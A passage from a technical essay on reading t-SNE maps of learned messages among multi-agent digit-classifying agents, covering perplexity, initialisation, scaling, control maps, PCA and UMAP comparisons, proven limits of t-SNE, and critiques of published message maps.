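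$$2^{H_i} = \text{perplexity}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j p_{j|i} \log_2 p_{j|i}$$

If a message had equal affinity to 30 others and none to the rest, its entropy $H_i$ would be $\log_2 30 \approx 4.9$ bits and its perplexity 30. Real affinities fade gradually, so perplexity is an effective number of neighbours rather than an exact count. Each message gets its own width, which is narrower where messages are denser.

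The program then makes the affinities symmetric, with $n$ the number of messages:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

This also gives every outlier some influence on the map, because its own affinities sum to one no matter how far away its neighbours are.

For the digit study, a map could use 1,000 messages from one time step, about 100 per digit, with a perplexity of 30. If two messages each have a thirtieth of their affinity on the other, then $p_{ij} = (1/30 + 1/30)/2000 \approx 0.000033$. If every pair had the same affinity, each would have about 0.000001. Near neighbours therefore have about 33 times the weight they would have if all pairs were equal, and most other pairs have almost none.

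In the plane, where message $i$ has position $y_i$, t-SNE computes affinities with a different formula, based on a Student-t distribution with one degree of freedom:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{\left(1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} \left(1 + \|y_k - y_l\|^2\right)^{-1}}$$

The aim is to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of affinities:

$$C = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

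This loss function heavily penalizes separating near neighbours, because a large $p_{ij}$ then multiplies the logarithm of a large ratio. It penalizes placing two unrelated messages side by side only slightly. If their $p_{ij}$ is almost zero, so is their term in the sum, and the only penalty arises because the $q_{ij}$ must sum to one, which leaves less for the true neighbours.

t-SNE uses a Student-t distribution in the plane because a plane has too little room to preserve all the distances between points in twelve dimensions. In twelve dimensions, 13 points can all be equally far from one another, but in a plane only three can. Doubling the radius of a ball in twelve dimensions multiplies its volume by 4,096, while doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by only four. A map that shows short distances accurately must therefore place moderately distant points much too far apart.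 An earlier version of the method used a Gaussian in the plane as well, and the many weak pulls between these points together drew the map towards its centre and closed the gaps between clusters.

The Student-t distribution has a heavier tail than the Gaussian, so affinity falls more slowly with distance. With the Gaussian, the affinity between two points drops to half its maximum at a distance of 0.83 and to one hundredth at 2.1. With the Student-t, these distances are 1 and 9.9. Close neighbours therefore stay about as close as they would with the Gaussian, while moderately dissimilar messages can be almost five times as far apart.

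To find the arrangement, the program starts with all the points close together and repeatedly moves each one a little in the direction that lowers the cost. The slope for point $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i} = 4 \sum_j \frac{(p_{ij} - q_{ij})(y_i - y_j)}{1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2}$$

t-SNE moves two points closer together if $p_{ij}$ is larger than $q_{ij}$, and further apart if it is smaller. Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, describe this movement as the result of two forces. Each point is attracted to its near neighbours in the original data, and all points repel each other.

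Part of a cluster can get stuck on the wrong side of another cluster. To make this less likely, t-SNE begins with early exaggeration, in which it multiplies all the $p_{ij}$ by a constant. The stronger attraction gathers neighbours into tight clumps with empty space between them, so the clumps can move past one another. Van der Maaten and Hinton multiplied by 4 for the first 50 of 1,000 iterations. Current programs usually multiply by 12 for the first 250.

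### Perplexity

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that t-SNE can produce well-separated clusters from barely separated data. No setting therefore guarantees a faithful map, but some are clearly worse than others.

Van der Maaten and Hinton wrote that t-SNE is fairly robust to changes in perplexity, with typical values between 5 and 50, and used 40 for a map of 6,000 MNIST images. Scikit-learn's *TSNE*, a widely used implementation, has a default of 30. The recommended range in its documentation is also 5 to 50, with a warning that different values can give significantly different results.

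A suitable perplexity depends on the size of the groups one hopes to see. If the digit messages form ten groups of 100, then at a perplexity of 30 each message's effective neighbours can all come from its own group. At 150, some neighbours must come from other groups, which pulls the groups together. At 5, only chains of small neighbourhoods hold a group of 100 together, so it may break into pieces.

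At low perplexity, t-SNE can miss real clusters or create spurious ones. In *ENS-t-SNE* (2022), standard t-SNE missed the two clusters in a 400-point dataset at perplexity 3 but found them at 100. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024) found that low perplexity created spurious sub-clusters in cell data. It proposes a score that flags points where the map is close to discontinuous. As perplexity rises, the highest scores fall quickly and then level off, and the paper recommends a perplexity near the point where they start to level off.

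Larger samples usually need a higher perplexity. *ProjectionPathExplorer* (2020), which draws sequences of decisions as paths on a map, suggests at least the square root of the number of points. Kobak and Berens use 1% of the sample size as a large perplexity and combine it with 30 by averaging the two sets of affinities. For all 9,000 digit messages, these rules give 95 and 90. For 1,000 messages, the square root is 32, close to the default. The 1% rule would give only 10, but Kobak and Berens apply it only to larger samples. For one time step, a sensible plan is to use 30 for the main map and show the same messages at 10 and 90 beside it.

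### Starting positions and seeds

The t-SNE cost function has many local minima, so the result depends on where the points start. *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (2017) shows that from a random start, t-SNE can tangle a straight line into a knot and never untangle it. When clusters are well separated, their relative positions depend mostly on the random seed.

The usual remedy is to start from the first two principal components, the two directions in which the messages vary most. Kobak and Berens scale these so that the first has a standard deviation of 0.0001, because t-SNE may converge badly if the points start far apart. In their tests, this start preserved large-scale structure better than random starts, without losing local detail. Scikit-learn has used it by default since version 1.2.

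Starting from the same principal components each time also makes the map reproducible, but a different start could still give a different map. To check whether a cluster depends on the start, researchers should also run t-SNE from several random seeds.

If the maps differ, the researcher has to choose one to publish. Van der Maaten and Hinton see little harm in picking the best of several runs, because the purpose is to see structure in the data at hand. The final Kullback–Leibler divergence is a better criterion than how well the colours separate, because it does not involve the digit labels. Choosing the map with the best-separated colours favours the conclusion that messages cluster by digit. *An evaluation of how connectopic mapping reveals visual field maps in V1*, a study of the visual cortex, ran t-SNE five times and kept the run with the lowest divergence. This comparison works only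 between runs with the same messages and perplexity, since changing either changes the affinities that the map has to match.

The step size, or learning rate, matters less for a small sample. Kobak and Berens recommend $n/12$ when that exceeds the older default of 200. For 1,000 messages, $n/12$ is only about 83, so the default applies. Scikit-learn's automatic setting would be 50, which is the same step size because scikit-learn divides the usual learning rate by four.

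### Scaling the twelve numbers

t-SNE normally uses ordinary Euclidean distance, so a number that varies widely counts for more than one that varies little. Suppose one of the twelve numbers in a message has a standard deviation of 10 and the other eleven have a standard deviation of 1. The first then accounts for about 90% of the average squared distance between messages, and the map shows little else.

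Standardizing prevents this by giving every number the same standard deviation, but it also inflates numbers that hardly vary and may contain nothing useful. Kobak and Berens generally recommend it when features are on different scales, but do not use it by default for their own data, where the scales are already similar.

For messages, the researcher can also map the 64 decoded numbers $d(m)$ instead of the 12 raw ones. The weights in the receiver's decoding layer may amplify a number with a small range or suppress one with a large range, so distances between decoded messages are closer to the differences that affect the receiver. If the clusters appear only with one kind of scaling, the researcher should say so.

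Many guides recommend reducing the data to 30 or 50 dimensions before running t-SNE. Twelve-number messages don't need this.

### One map for all time steps, or one for each

Mousavi and colleagues made separate maps for an early and a late step. Separate maps keep most messages from the same episode apart and show each step in as much detail as possible. However, the maps don't share coordinates, so a cluster at the top left of one has no connection with a cluster at the top left of the other. Separate maps also hide changes in scale, because t-SNE fits the widths $\sigma_i$ anew for each. If early messages differed only in the third decimal place and late ones differed by whole units, the two maps could look equally spread out.

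A joint map puts all the messages in one space, which makes such changes visible. *Characterization of CD34+ Cells from Patients with Acute Myeloid Leukemia (AML)* tagged each blood cell with its patient, merged all the cells, ran t-SNE once and drew the groups in separate panels. Tagging each message with its time step in the same way would give nine comparable panels.

But the map may then separate messages mainly by time. In *M2I2* (2025), a t-SNE map of the combined messages in a combat game separated the agents' search phase from their fighting phase. If the digit messages also separated by step, each digit could appear as nine small clusters, and links between messages from the same episode could distort the layout further.

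Kobak and Berens describe a compromise in which they make one map, place each new point at the median map position of its ten nearest neighbours among the old points, and run t-SNE on the new points from there. The second map then has roughly the same layout as the first. This assumes that the new points are close to some of the old ones, which may be true of messages after six and seven patches but probably not of messages after one and seven.

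### Colouring the map

Mousavi and colleagues coloured their maps only by the true digit. Recolouring the points does not require running t-SNE again, and de Bodt and colleagues recommend trying any recorded information that was not used to make the map.

| Colour by | What to look for |
|---|---|
| True digit | Whether messages group by world state |
| Sender's current prediction | Whether messages about misread digits lie with the digit the sender predicts |
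| Sender's confidence | Whether confident and unsure senders occupy different parts of a cluster |
| Position | Whether the groups are really places in the image |
| Sender | Whether each agent has its own region |
| Time step (joint maps only) | Whether messages mainly reflect how long the episode has lasted |
| Next move | Whether messages group by where the sender is about to go |

Some of these are correlated. Because the agents start from fixed positions, a map coloured by sender looks much like one coloured by position early in an episode. The recording with random movement helps separate position from digit.

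When messages are discrete, a heat map can show position more directly. *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams* (2022) plotted the nine message vectors an agent used and, for a chosen message, drew a heat map of where agents were when they sent it.

It also helps to look at the images that produced the messages in each cluster. Lin and colleagues used t-SNE to map 4,096 messages from their game with a red and a blue door, grouped them with a clustering algorithm, and inspected the corresponding images. One cluster came from moments when neither agent could see a door, and another from when the red door was opened. For the digit agents, the equivalent is to display a few dozen patches from each cluster. The clustering algorithm should run on the full messages. De Bodt and colleagues advise against running it on the two-dimensional positions, since it will pick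 up the map's distortions.

Drawing choices can also mislead. If the program draws all the 9s last, they cover the other digits, so the plotting order should be random. The two axes should have the same scale. They should have no tick marks, because distances on a t-SNE map have no units. The colour scale for confidence should make equal differences in confidence look equal.

### Control maps

A map of learned messages is hard to judge on its own. Control maps made with the same images, settings and colours show how much of the pattern would appear anyway.

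As one control, the researcher keeps the trained memory vectors, gives the message head's two layers new random weights, and maps the resulting twelve numbers. Several random heads are better than one, because they can differ by chance. If their maps show the same clusters as the trained head's map, the clusters are not evidence that the head learned to send anything in particular.

Another control uses the first message an agent composes, after it has seen one patch but before it has received any information from other agents. Mousavi and colleagues' early map probably shows these messages, not the zeros that start an episode. Such a map also needs a check on the patches, because MNIST digits have blank margins and agents that start there may all see the same empty square. A lack of clusters would then reflect the starting positions rather than the absence of communication.

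The third control maps what the agents saw. For each message, the researcher pastes the patches the sender has seen so far into a blank image and runs t-SNE on the pixels. This control is needed because whole MNIST images cluster by digit without any agents. In van der Maaten and Hinton's map of 6,000 images, the digits separated almost perfectly. In a variant of the method that also used the other 54,000 training images, labelling each point by its nearest neighbour gave an error rate of 5.13% on the map, compared with 5.75% on the original pixels. Messages that only passed on a compressed picture could therefore cluster by digit too. The patches cover only part of each image, so their map should be less clear, and the comparison tests whether the messages separate the digits better than the patches do.

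You can also map the observations and colour each one by the message the agent sent in response. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) did this for agents with discrete messages in a predator–prey game. People then used the map to choose one agent's messages. They found where each new observation fell on the map and sent the message most common nearby. The team of agents did only slightly worse than when that agent chose its own messages. For the digit agents, a map like this would show whether similar patches lead to similar messages.

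### PCA and UMAP

Principal component analysis (PCA) can also make the map on its own, without t-SNE. It projects the messages onto the two directions in which they vary most, so it needs no random seed or perplexity, and distances on the map are true distances in those two directions. However, the map leaves out variation in every other direction. The two components captured 49% of the variation in one of de Bodt and colleagues' data sets of mouse cells, but less than 7% in a collection of Wikipedia paragraphs. PCA may do well here because each message has only twelve numbers, and the percentage of variation captured by the two components will show whether it does.

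Kobak and Berens compared t-SNE and PCA on artificial data with 15 clusters. Default t-SNE preserved 13% of each point's ten nearest neighbours, while PCA preserved almost none. But PCA correctly showed which clusters were closest to each other, and t-SNE preserved only 23% of these relationships. Because the two methods preserve different things, clusters that appear in both maps are more convincing than clusters that appear in only one.

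UMAP is a newer method that also tries to keep neighbours together. It attracts them more strongly than t-SNE does, so its clusters look tighter. Its main settings are the number of neighbours, which corresponds to perplexity, and a minimum distance between points. *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise* notes that the two methods perform similarly from identical starting positions. UMAP's map also depends on those positions. In *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, a random start split one type of immune cell into two groups on opposite sides of another cluster, although the groups shared many neighbours. Because t-SNE and UMAP both work from nearest neighbours, a pattern that appears in both is less strongly confirmed than one that appears in both t-SNE and PCA.

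### What to report

De Bodt and colleagues recommend stating the software version and all parameters, mentioning which other settings the researchers tried, and publishing additional maps as supplements. If a map is important to the argument, they also suggest reporting how well it preserves neighbours. For the digit study, a full report would look like this:

| Item | Suggested report | Mousavi and colleagues' report |
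|---|---|---|
| Agents | Number, patch size, training stage, learned or random movement | "After training" only |
| Messages | 500 test images, 50 per digit; both senders; patches seen | 500 trajectories; $t=0$ and $t=6$ |
| Scaling | Raw, standardized or decoded | Not stated |
| t-SNE settings | Perplexity 30, with 10 and 90 as supplements; iterations, learning rate, exaggeration, software version | Not stated |
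| Starting positions | PCA, plus five random seeds | Not stated |
| Accuracy of the map | Final divergence; share of ten nearest neighbours preserved | Not stated |
| Colours | All those in the colouring table | True digit |
| Controls | Untrained heads, first messages, patches | Early messages ($t=0$) |

The report should also explain how the researchers chose the map they show. *Jevolution* (2026), a framework for studying communication among AI agents in a simulated habitat, includes a picture of one of its six pairs of runs and explains that the researchers picked the first pair by number, after collecting the data, and not for its appearance. It also provides digital fingerprints of the input files and a script that redraws the picture without rerunning the simulation. A thousand twelve-number messages and their labels fit in a small file, so a team that publishes a message map can easily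 do the same.

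## Reading the map: what clusters of messages show

A t-SNE map can show clear groups when the messages barely cluster, and it can miss groups that exist. Mathematicians have proved results about both errors, and these results limit what anyone can conclude from a map like the one Mousavi and colleagues published.

### When real clusters appear

Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, proved that t-SNE finds clusters that are round enough and far enough apart. They count a map as a full success if any two points in a cluster are at most half as far apart as either is from any point outside it. Their condition on the data uses a typical squared distance $w$ within clusters. Each point must have at least 51% of its cluster within this distance. For $n$ points and some number $\gamma$, all pairs must also satisfy

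$$\|x_i - x_j\|^2 \ge \frac{w}{1+\gamma} \ \text{(same cluster)}, \qquad \|x_i - x_j\|^2 \ge (1 + \gamma \log n)\, w \ \text{(different clusters)}$$

If $w$ differs between two clusters, the larger value applies. When the data meet this condition and no cluster is too small, t-SNE with early exaggeration succeeds with high probability. In high dimensions, the condition allows clusters to overlap considerably. For round Gaussian clusters in $d$ dimensions, the centres need to be only about $d^{1/4}$ apart, ignoring constants and logarithms, although each cluster has a radius of about $d^{1/2}$.

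The condition is much harder to meet in twelve dimensions. Suppose that 1,000 messages form ten round Gaussian groups of 100. Within a group, the squared distance between the closest pair is then only about a seventh of the median squared distance, so the first inequality requires $\gamma$ to be at least 6. Since $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$, the second requires squared distances between groups to be at least 42 times $w$, which is far enough apart that a researcher could find the groups without t-SNE.

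Real data rarely meet the condition either. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, tested seven data sets with known clusters, using values of $\gamma$ from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{10}$. Every data set violated the requirement on distances between clusters at every value. They also found that the assumption behind the related guarantee in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* fails even for the sample of MNIST digits that paper used as an example.

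The theorem also doesn't match how t-SNE is usually run. Li and Mossel (2026) point out in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* that the guarantee describes the map at the end of early exaggeration, with an exaggeration factor that grows in proportion to the number of points. Standard programs use a factor of 12 and then run many more iterations without exaggeration. In their experiments, the final map differed considerably from the map at the end of early exaggeration.

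t-SNE can work well without a theorem to guarantee it, as it does when separating MNIST digits. But even where the guarantee applies, it only lets us infer that clusters in the data will appear as clusters on the map. Someone looking at a map of messages needs the converse, that clusters on the map correspond to clusters in the messages.

### Why the gaps on the map can't be measured

Bergam and colleagues proved that the strength of the clusters in the data cannot be read off the map. They measure strength with the silhouette score. For each point, let $u$ be the average distance to the other points in its own cluster and $v$ the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The point's score is

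$$s = \frac{v - u}{\max(u, v)}$$

and the silhouette score of the data set is the average over all points. It is close to 1 for tight, distant clusters and close to 0 when a point is about as far from its own cluster as from the next one. The theorem says that for any clustered data set there are others with the same t-SNE maps at every perplexity, but with a silhouette score as close to zero as one likes.

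The reason is that t-SNE ignores any constant added to all the squared distances. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance between messages $i$ and $j$, adding $C$ to every squared distance changes the affinity to

$$\frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2 + C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \ne i} e^{-(d_{ik}^2 + C)/2\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\, e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2} \sum_{k \ne i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}} = p_{j|i}$$

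The factor containing $C$ cancels, so the affinities are the same for both data sets. Their entropy is also the same, so the same width $\sigma_i$ gives the chosen perplexity. Since t-SNE matches the map to these affinities, the two data sets have the same possible maps.

Suppose that points in the same cluster are a distance of 1 apart and points in different clusters are 2 apart. The silhouette score is then $(2-1)/2 = 0.5$. Now add 96 to every squared distance, so that 1 and 4 become 97 and 100. The distances are now about 9.85 and 10, and the silhouette score falls to about 0.015 because points in different clusters are only 1.5% further apart than points in the same cluster. But the squared distances still differ by 3, and t-SNE's affinities depend only on that difference. With a width of 1, a point's affinity to a member of its own cluster is $e^{3/2} \approx 4.5$ times its affinity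 to a point in another cluster, both before and after the change.

Bergam and colleagues built such an impostor for a real data set of 2,638 blood cells. The impostor's t-SNE map was almost indistinguishable from the original's, although the clusters in its data were far weaker. Each cell's neighbours stayed in the same order, but the nearest one was closer than the others by a much smaller margin. A map can therefore show correctly which messages are closest to one another without showing how much closer they are.

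t-SNE ignores a constant added to every squared distance, which can be useful. Independent noise spread over thousands of dimensions adds nearly the same amount to each squared distance, so t-SNE can recover groups that the noise has almost hidden. This filtering helps a viewer who wants to know whether groups exist, but it can mislead a viewer who wants to know how distinct they are, because it exaggerates their separation.

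### Unstable maps and misplaced neighbours

When points are almost equally far apart, tiny changes in their distances can also produce a very different t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues proved that any two maps t-SNE can produce from $n$ points can come from two data sets whose squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage. In a demonstration, they took 200 points that were all the same distance apart and changed the distances by at most 1%. The resulting maps were strikingly different, depending on which distances they changed.

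Li and Mossel proved that if more than three points are all exactly the same distance apart, the best possible map puts them all on the same spot. The same happens if the perplexity is at least $n-1$, because every point then has equal affinity to all the others. They found a similar collapse for points scattered at random over a very high-dimensional sphere, if all the widths $\sigma_i$ are equal. The best map crowds nearly all of these points into a tiny region, and even within it, most points have a close neighbour that was far away in the data.

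In high dimensions, adding a single point can also ruin a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues used t-SNE to map 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and it separated the clusters cleanly. When they added one point at the average of all the others, the two clusters disappeared from the map. In so many dimensions, the points of a cluster lie in nearly perpendicular directions from its centre, so most of them are closer to the average than to each other. The new point therefore became the nearest neighbour of almost every other point and took much of the affinity that had linked points within each cluster. Adding the point hardly affected PCA.

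Any method would make some errors. A message can have several near neighbours that are not near one another. If "near" means closer than some fixed distance, a plane has room for at most five such neighbours, because among six, two would have to be near each other. Twelve dimensions have room for at least 24. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) shows that for the overwhelming majority of possible patterns of neighbours among $n$ points, keeping neighbours close and others apart takes a number of dimensions that grows with $\log n$. This is typically true even of data with pronounced clusters. A flat map of a large data set will therefore nearly always put some points beside the wrong neighbours, so the position of any single message is weak evidence about that message.

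### Hidden outliers and missed clusters

A t-SNE map also cannot show an extreme outlier, however far it lies from the rest of the data. Bergam and colleagues proved that, for large data sets, the gap between one point and all the others on a finished map is at most about 3.3 times the width of the rest of the map (or 3.3 units, if the rest is less than one unit wide). In practice the gap was rarely more than 0.2 times that width. This happens because every point's affinities sum to one, so even a very remote point is strongly attracted to the points nearest to it.

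They tested this on records of 5,050 financial accounts, 50 of them fraudulent. The fraudulent ones were outliers in the data, and PCA kept most of them apart, but t-SNE mixed them in with the rest. Someone monitoring agents for a rare, unusual message should therefore not expect it to stand out on a t-SNE map. Sorting the messages by distance from their nearest neighbor would be a better way to find it.

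t-SNE can also fail to show whole clusters. Yang and colleagues found five large data sets in which it failed to show the main groups, although the affinities, once sorted by group, were clearly concentrated within them. Three of the maps looked like a single diamond made of many small fragments. For those three data sets, they tried perplexities from 10 to 150, lighter tails than usual for the distribution in the plane, and two other optimization programs, but none of these revealed the groups.

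The optimization programs often reached a lower Kullback–Leibler divergence, the quantity t-SNE minimizes, without improving the map. A different method, Stochastic Cluster Embedding, showed the groups clearly even though its maps had a higher divergence. Choosing the run with the lowest divergence is still a fair way to avoid picking a map for its colours, but it does not guarantee the most faithful clusters.

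### What applies to messages of twelve numbers

The impostors are less of a concern for short messages than for other data. Adding a constant to all the squared distances among $n$ points generally requires $n-1$ dimensions, which is 999 for a map of 1,000 messages, but a digit agent's message has only 12. At most 13 such messages can be equally far from one another, so the distances among 1,000 of them can't all be nearly equal.

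Noise can't produce the effect in twelve dimensions either. If random noise in the twelve numbers added 96 to the squared distances on average, the amount added would vary from pair to pair with a standard deviation of about 39. That variation would hide a difference of 3 between clusters, so t-SNE could detect little of it.

The attack that adds a single point at the average also depends on high dimensions. In a round Gaussian group of 100 messages whose numbers each have a variance of 1, a typical message is at a squared distance of 12 from the centre. The squared distance to its nearest neighbour is only about 9, so a new message at the centre would not usually become its nearest neighbour.

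Other failures can occur even in data with few dimensions. The limit on outliers applies to any data, and Yang and colleagues found missing clusters in a data set with just nine dimensions, although it had 58,000 points, far more than a typical map of messages. t-SNE may also still exaggerate separation, though less than in the impostors, by drawing a clear gap between two groups of messages that nearly touch.

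Anyone who has the messages can check the distances directly. The silhouette score of the twelve-number vectors, grouped by true digit, measures how distinct the groups are. A grid of all the pairwise distances, with the messages sorted by digit, shows which groups are close together and whether a few stray messages account for a low score. A researcher can also count how many of each message's ten nearest neighbours share its digit. If the ten digits are equally common, about 10% would match by chance. The count should exclude messages from the same image, because they always share a digit.

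These checks are still needed when the data are reduced with PCA before running t-SNE. PCA breaks the exact invariance to an added constant, but Bergam and colleagues still found data sets with similar maps and very different silhouette scores. UMAP has related weaknesses. It produced similar clusters for the blood cells and their impostor, though in different positions, and it was just as unstable when all the distances were nearly equal.

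### Rereading the digit map

Despite these limits, the late map that Mousavi and colleagues published is good evidence that the agents' messages reveal the digit. t-SNE never receives the digit labels, so it can widen the gaps between groups but cannot sort messages by digit. If messages about 3s lie together on the map and apart from messages about 7s, they must also have tended to be neighbours in the original twelve dimensions.

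Their conclusion that the agents broadcast beliefs about the digit goes further. The colours on the map show the true digit, not the digit that the sender would have named, though the two usually coincide. If the senders' current predictions were right for 90% of the images, 900 of 1,000 messages would have the same colour under either scheme, and only the other 100 could help to show whether messages reflect the true digit or the sender's belief. If the messages carry beliefs, one about a 9 that its sender took for a 4 would appear among the 4s in the colour for 9. The authors do not discuss such points, which would look like flaws in the clustering but would be some of the best evidence for their interpretation.

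The ten groups also don't show that the messages convey how confident the senders are, because agents that sent only their best guess would produce ten groups too. Agents that sent their full beliefs could produce the same map. Their undecided messages might form bridges between groups, for example between the 4s and the 9s, but few agents may still be undecided after seven patches, and t-SNE tends to break up thin bridges.

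The early map, at $t=0$, may not be a useful baseline for the late one. Mousavi and colleagues describe its messages as coming from before any communication. If these messages are the zeros that start every episode in their pseudo-code, they are identical, and a perfect map would place them all at one point. Any spread would come from t-SNE's random starting positions, so the absence of clusters would not show anything about what untrained or isolated agents send.

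This is only an inference from the pseudo-code, and the time labels make it more likely that the map shows the first messages the agents composed. Repeating the experiment would help settle the question. The agents start from fixed positions and process their own coordinates, so their first real messages would probably form a group for each starting position, while a map of zeros would have no such groups.

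Even if the early map shows real messages, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of communication. Between the two maps, each agent also sees more patches and moves to places that may depend on the digit. An agent working alone would also know more about the digit after seven patches than after one, so its messages could cluster too. A better comparison would use messages from the same late step with the channel switched off throughout the episode. If these clustered just as well, the clusters would not depend on the agents hearing from each other.

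A more basic reason to expect clusters is that training adjusts each agent's memory vector so that a small network can read the digit from it at the end of the episode. By then, memory vectors for different digits should be easy to tell apart, and many ways of compressing them would preserve the difference. Suppose we replaced the message head with a random linear function that turned the 64 numbers into 12. It would multiply each squared distance between memory vectors by a random factor with a standard deviation of about 41% of its mean. If squared distances between memory vectors for different digits were typically several times larger than those for the same digit, most of the grouping would survive.

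So the clusters may come mostly from training the agents to classify digits, not from training them to communicate. This is why a map made with untrained message heads is an important control. The agents made fewer errors when they could exchange messages, which suggests that the messages contained something useful. But the map doesn't show what that was, and the sent messages could form clusters even if receivers ignored them.

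### Other published maps of messages

Researchers in many fields use such maps to confirm claims as well as to explore data. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), which examined biology, chemistry, physics and business, warns that both uses can lead to biased or spurious interpretations. Work on communicating agents has the same problem, and several published maps can be explained more simply than they are in the original papers.

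Researchers often look at what was happening when agents sent the messages in a cluster, then treat that as what the messages mean. Lin and colleagues describe a cluster of messages sent while the red door was open, and suggest that one agent was signalling the other to open the blue door. But the sender may only have been reporting that the red door was open, which would be enough for its partner to act on.

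Lin and colleagues describe one cluster as coming from moments when neither agent could see a door. This matches the images but overstates what the messages carry. Each message depends only on its sender's current view, so it cannot convey that the partner sees no door either. However, Lin and colleagues did not rely on the map alone. They separately examined whether messages affected what the receivers did.

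A t-SNE map in *Efficient Communication via Self-supervised Information Aggregation* (2023) raises a similar difficulty. It plots the vectors that agents in the combat game StarCraft form by combining the messages they receive. Vectors from the search for the enemy lie far from those formed during the battle and at its end, and the paper takes this to mean that the vectors reflect the true state of the game. But the phase of the game is one of the easiest things to detect, because an agent in battle can usually see an enemy for itself, so separation by phase does not show that the vectors contain anything an agent needed its teammates to tell it.

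The paper also notes that vectors from different starting conditions become intertwined during the battle, and interprets this as a sign that they have picked up information about the reward. A t-SNE map is weak evidence for this, since the vectors could also overlap because the battles are similar or because a two-dimensional map has too little room to separate them. *M2I2*, which found the same separation by phase on the same StarCraft scenario, has better evidence that its vectors describe the state. It trained a network to reconstruct the state from limited messages and reported that the reconstruction error fell quickly.

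It helps to colour the same map by several variables. Bokade, Jin and Amato (2023) did this in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on Representational Communication for Large-Scale Traffic Signal Control*, where the agents are traffic lights that send their neighbours messages of up to five numbers. The researchers recorded one agent's messages over 100 episodes in a simulated grid of 16 intersections. They drew the map four times, coloured by the average speed, density and queue length of the approaching traffic, and by the agent's action. All four variables formed visible patterns, and the researchers concluded that the messages convey both what the agent observes and what it intends to do.

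The patterns show that messages correlate with both the traffic an agent observes and the action it chooses. But a traffic light chooses its action largely because of the traffic it observes. If its messages contained only queue lengths, a map coloured by action would still show a pattern wherever long queues led to a particular choice. Separating observations from intentions would require situations with similar traffic in which the agent acted differently. Bokade and colleagues noticed that density and queue length were hard to distinguish on the map because they tend to rise and fall together.

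Comparisons between systems can also mislead. *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* used UMAP to compare messages from one method, whose agents communicate, with internal vectors from another, whose agents do not. The messages formed tighter groups, which the paper interprets as a shared pattern of communication. But neither t-SNE nor UMAP reliably preserves how compact a group is. The two sets of agents also used different networks, and the communicating agents had an additional training target that linked each message to its sender's action. This target could have produced tighter groups even if no receiver had used the messages. A fairer comparison would keep the network and training targets the same, remove only the channel, and measure the spread of the vectors in their original space.

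Similar maps can also make two agents seem to share more than they do. The agents in *Compositional Obverter Communication Learning From Raw Visual Input* (2018) learned to describe coloured shapes to each other. The paper shows t-SNE maps of how each agent's visual network represents 1,600 images, and both maps have similar clusters for colours and shapes. It concludes that when one agent thinks of red and describes it, the other also thinks of something red. But these maps contain no messages, and two networks that separately learned to recognize the same shapes might organize them in similar ways. The paper has other evidence that the agents understand colour and shape, but the similarity of the maps is only weak evidence that they share a code.

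### What one may infer from a map

The table applies to cases where the researcher froze the network, used new images and saw the same pattern with several random seeds. Even then, each inference in the middle column is safer if the researcher also checks the distances between the original messages.

| Pattern on the map | Permitted inference | Inference that needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Messages about the same digit lie together | The messages reveal something about the digit | The messages carry the sender's belief about it |
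| Wide gaps separate the groups | Messages mostly have neighbours from their own group | The groups are far apart in the original space |
| One group is tighter than another, or one system's groups are tighter | None about the spread of the messages | The tighter code is more consistent or more widely shared |
| Messages form no groups | t-SNE found none at these settings | The messages contain no information about the digit |
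| No message stands far apart | None about outliers | The agents never send unusual messages |
| Groups appear at a late step but not at an early one | The digit is easier to see in the late messages | Communication between the agents caused the change |
| Groups match phases of the task | The messages vary with the phase | Receivers learn the phase from the messages |
| Colours for observations and actions both form patterns | The messages are correlated with both | The messages convey an intention as well as an observation |
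| Two agents' maps look alike | Both agents separate similar categories | The agents understand each other's messages |

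## Measuring belief content in the full message vectors

A t-SNE map reduces a digit agent's message from twelve numbers to two. A researcher can directly measure how much information the full twelve numbers carry about the sender's belief. This requires a reference belief for every message, which is what the sender ought to believe, so the researcher establishes that first.

### A reference belief

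In a small world with known rules, such as the T-Maze, Bayes' rule gives the reference exactly. In a continuous world, such as a floor on which a robot could be anywhere, the exact calculation is usually impossible, so a particle filter approximates it. The filter keeps many weighted guesses at the world state, called particles. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) describes the standard procedure. Each update moves the particles according to a model of how the world changes, then reweights them by how well they fit the latest observation. When a few particles hold nearly all the weight, the filter can resample, which replaces poor guesses with copies of good ones. Running the filter twice with different random numbers shows how rough the approximation is.

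Nobody knows the rules that produce handwriting, so for images a classifier has to supply the reference belief. The researcher pastes the patches an agent has seen into a blank image and trains a separate network, using a logarithmic penalty, to predict the digit. This penalty is lowest on average when the network outputs the true probabilities, so the output approximates the belief that the pixels justify. The classifier should also get a second image that marks the visited pixels, because otherwise empty background looks the same as a region the agent has never visited.

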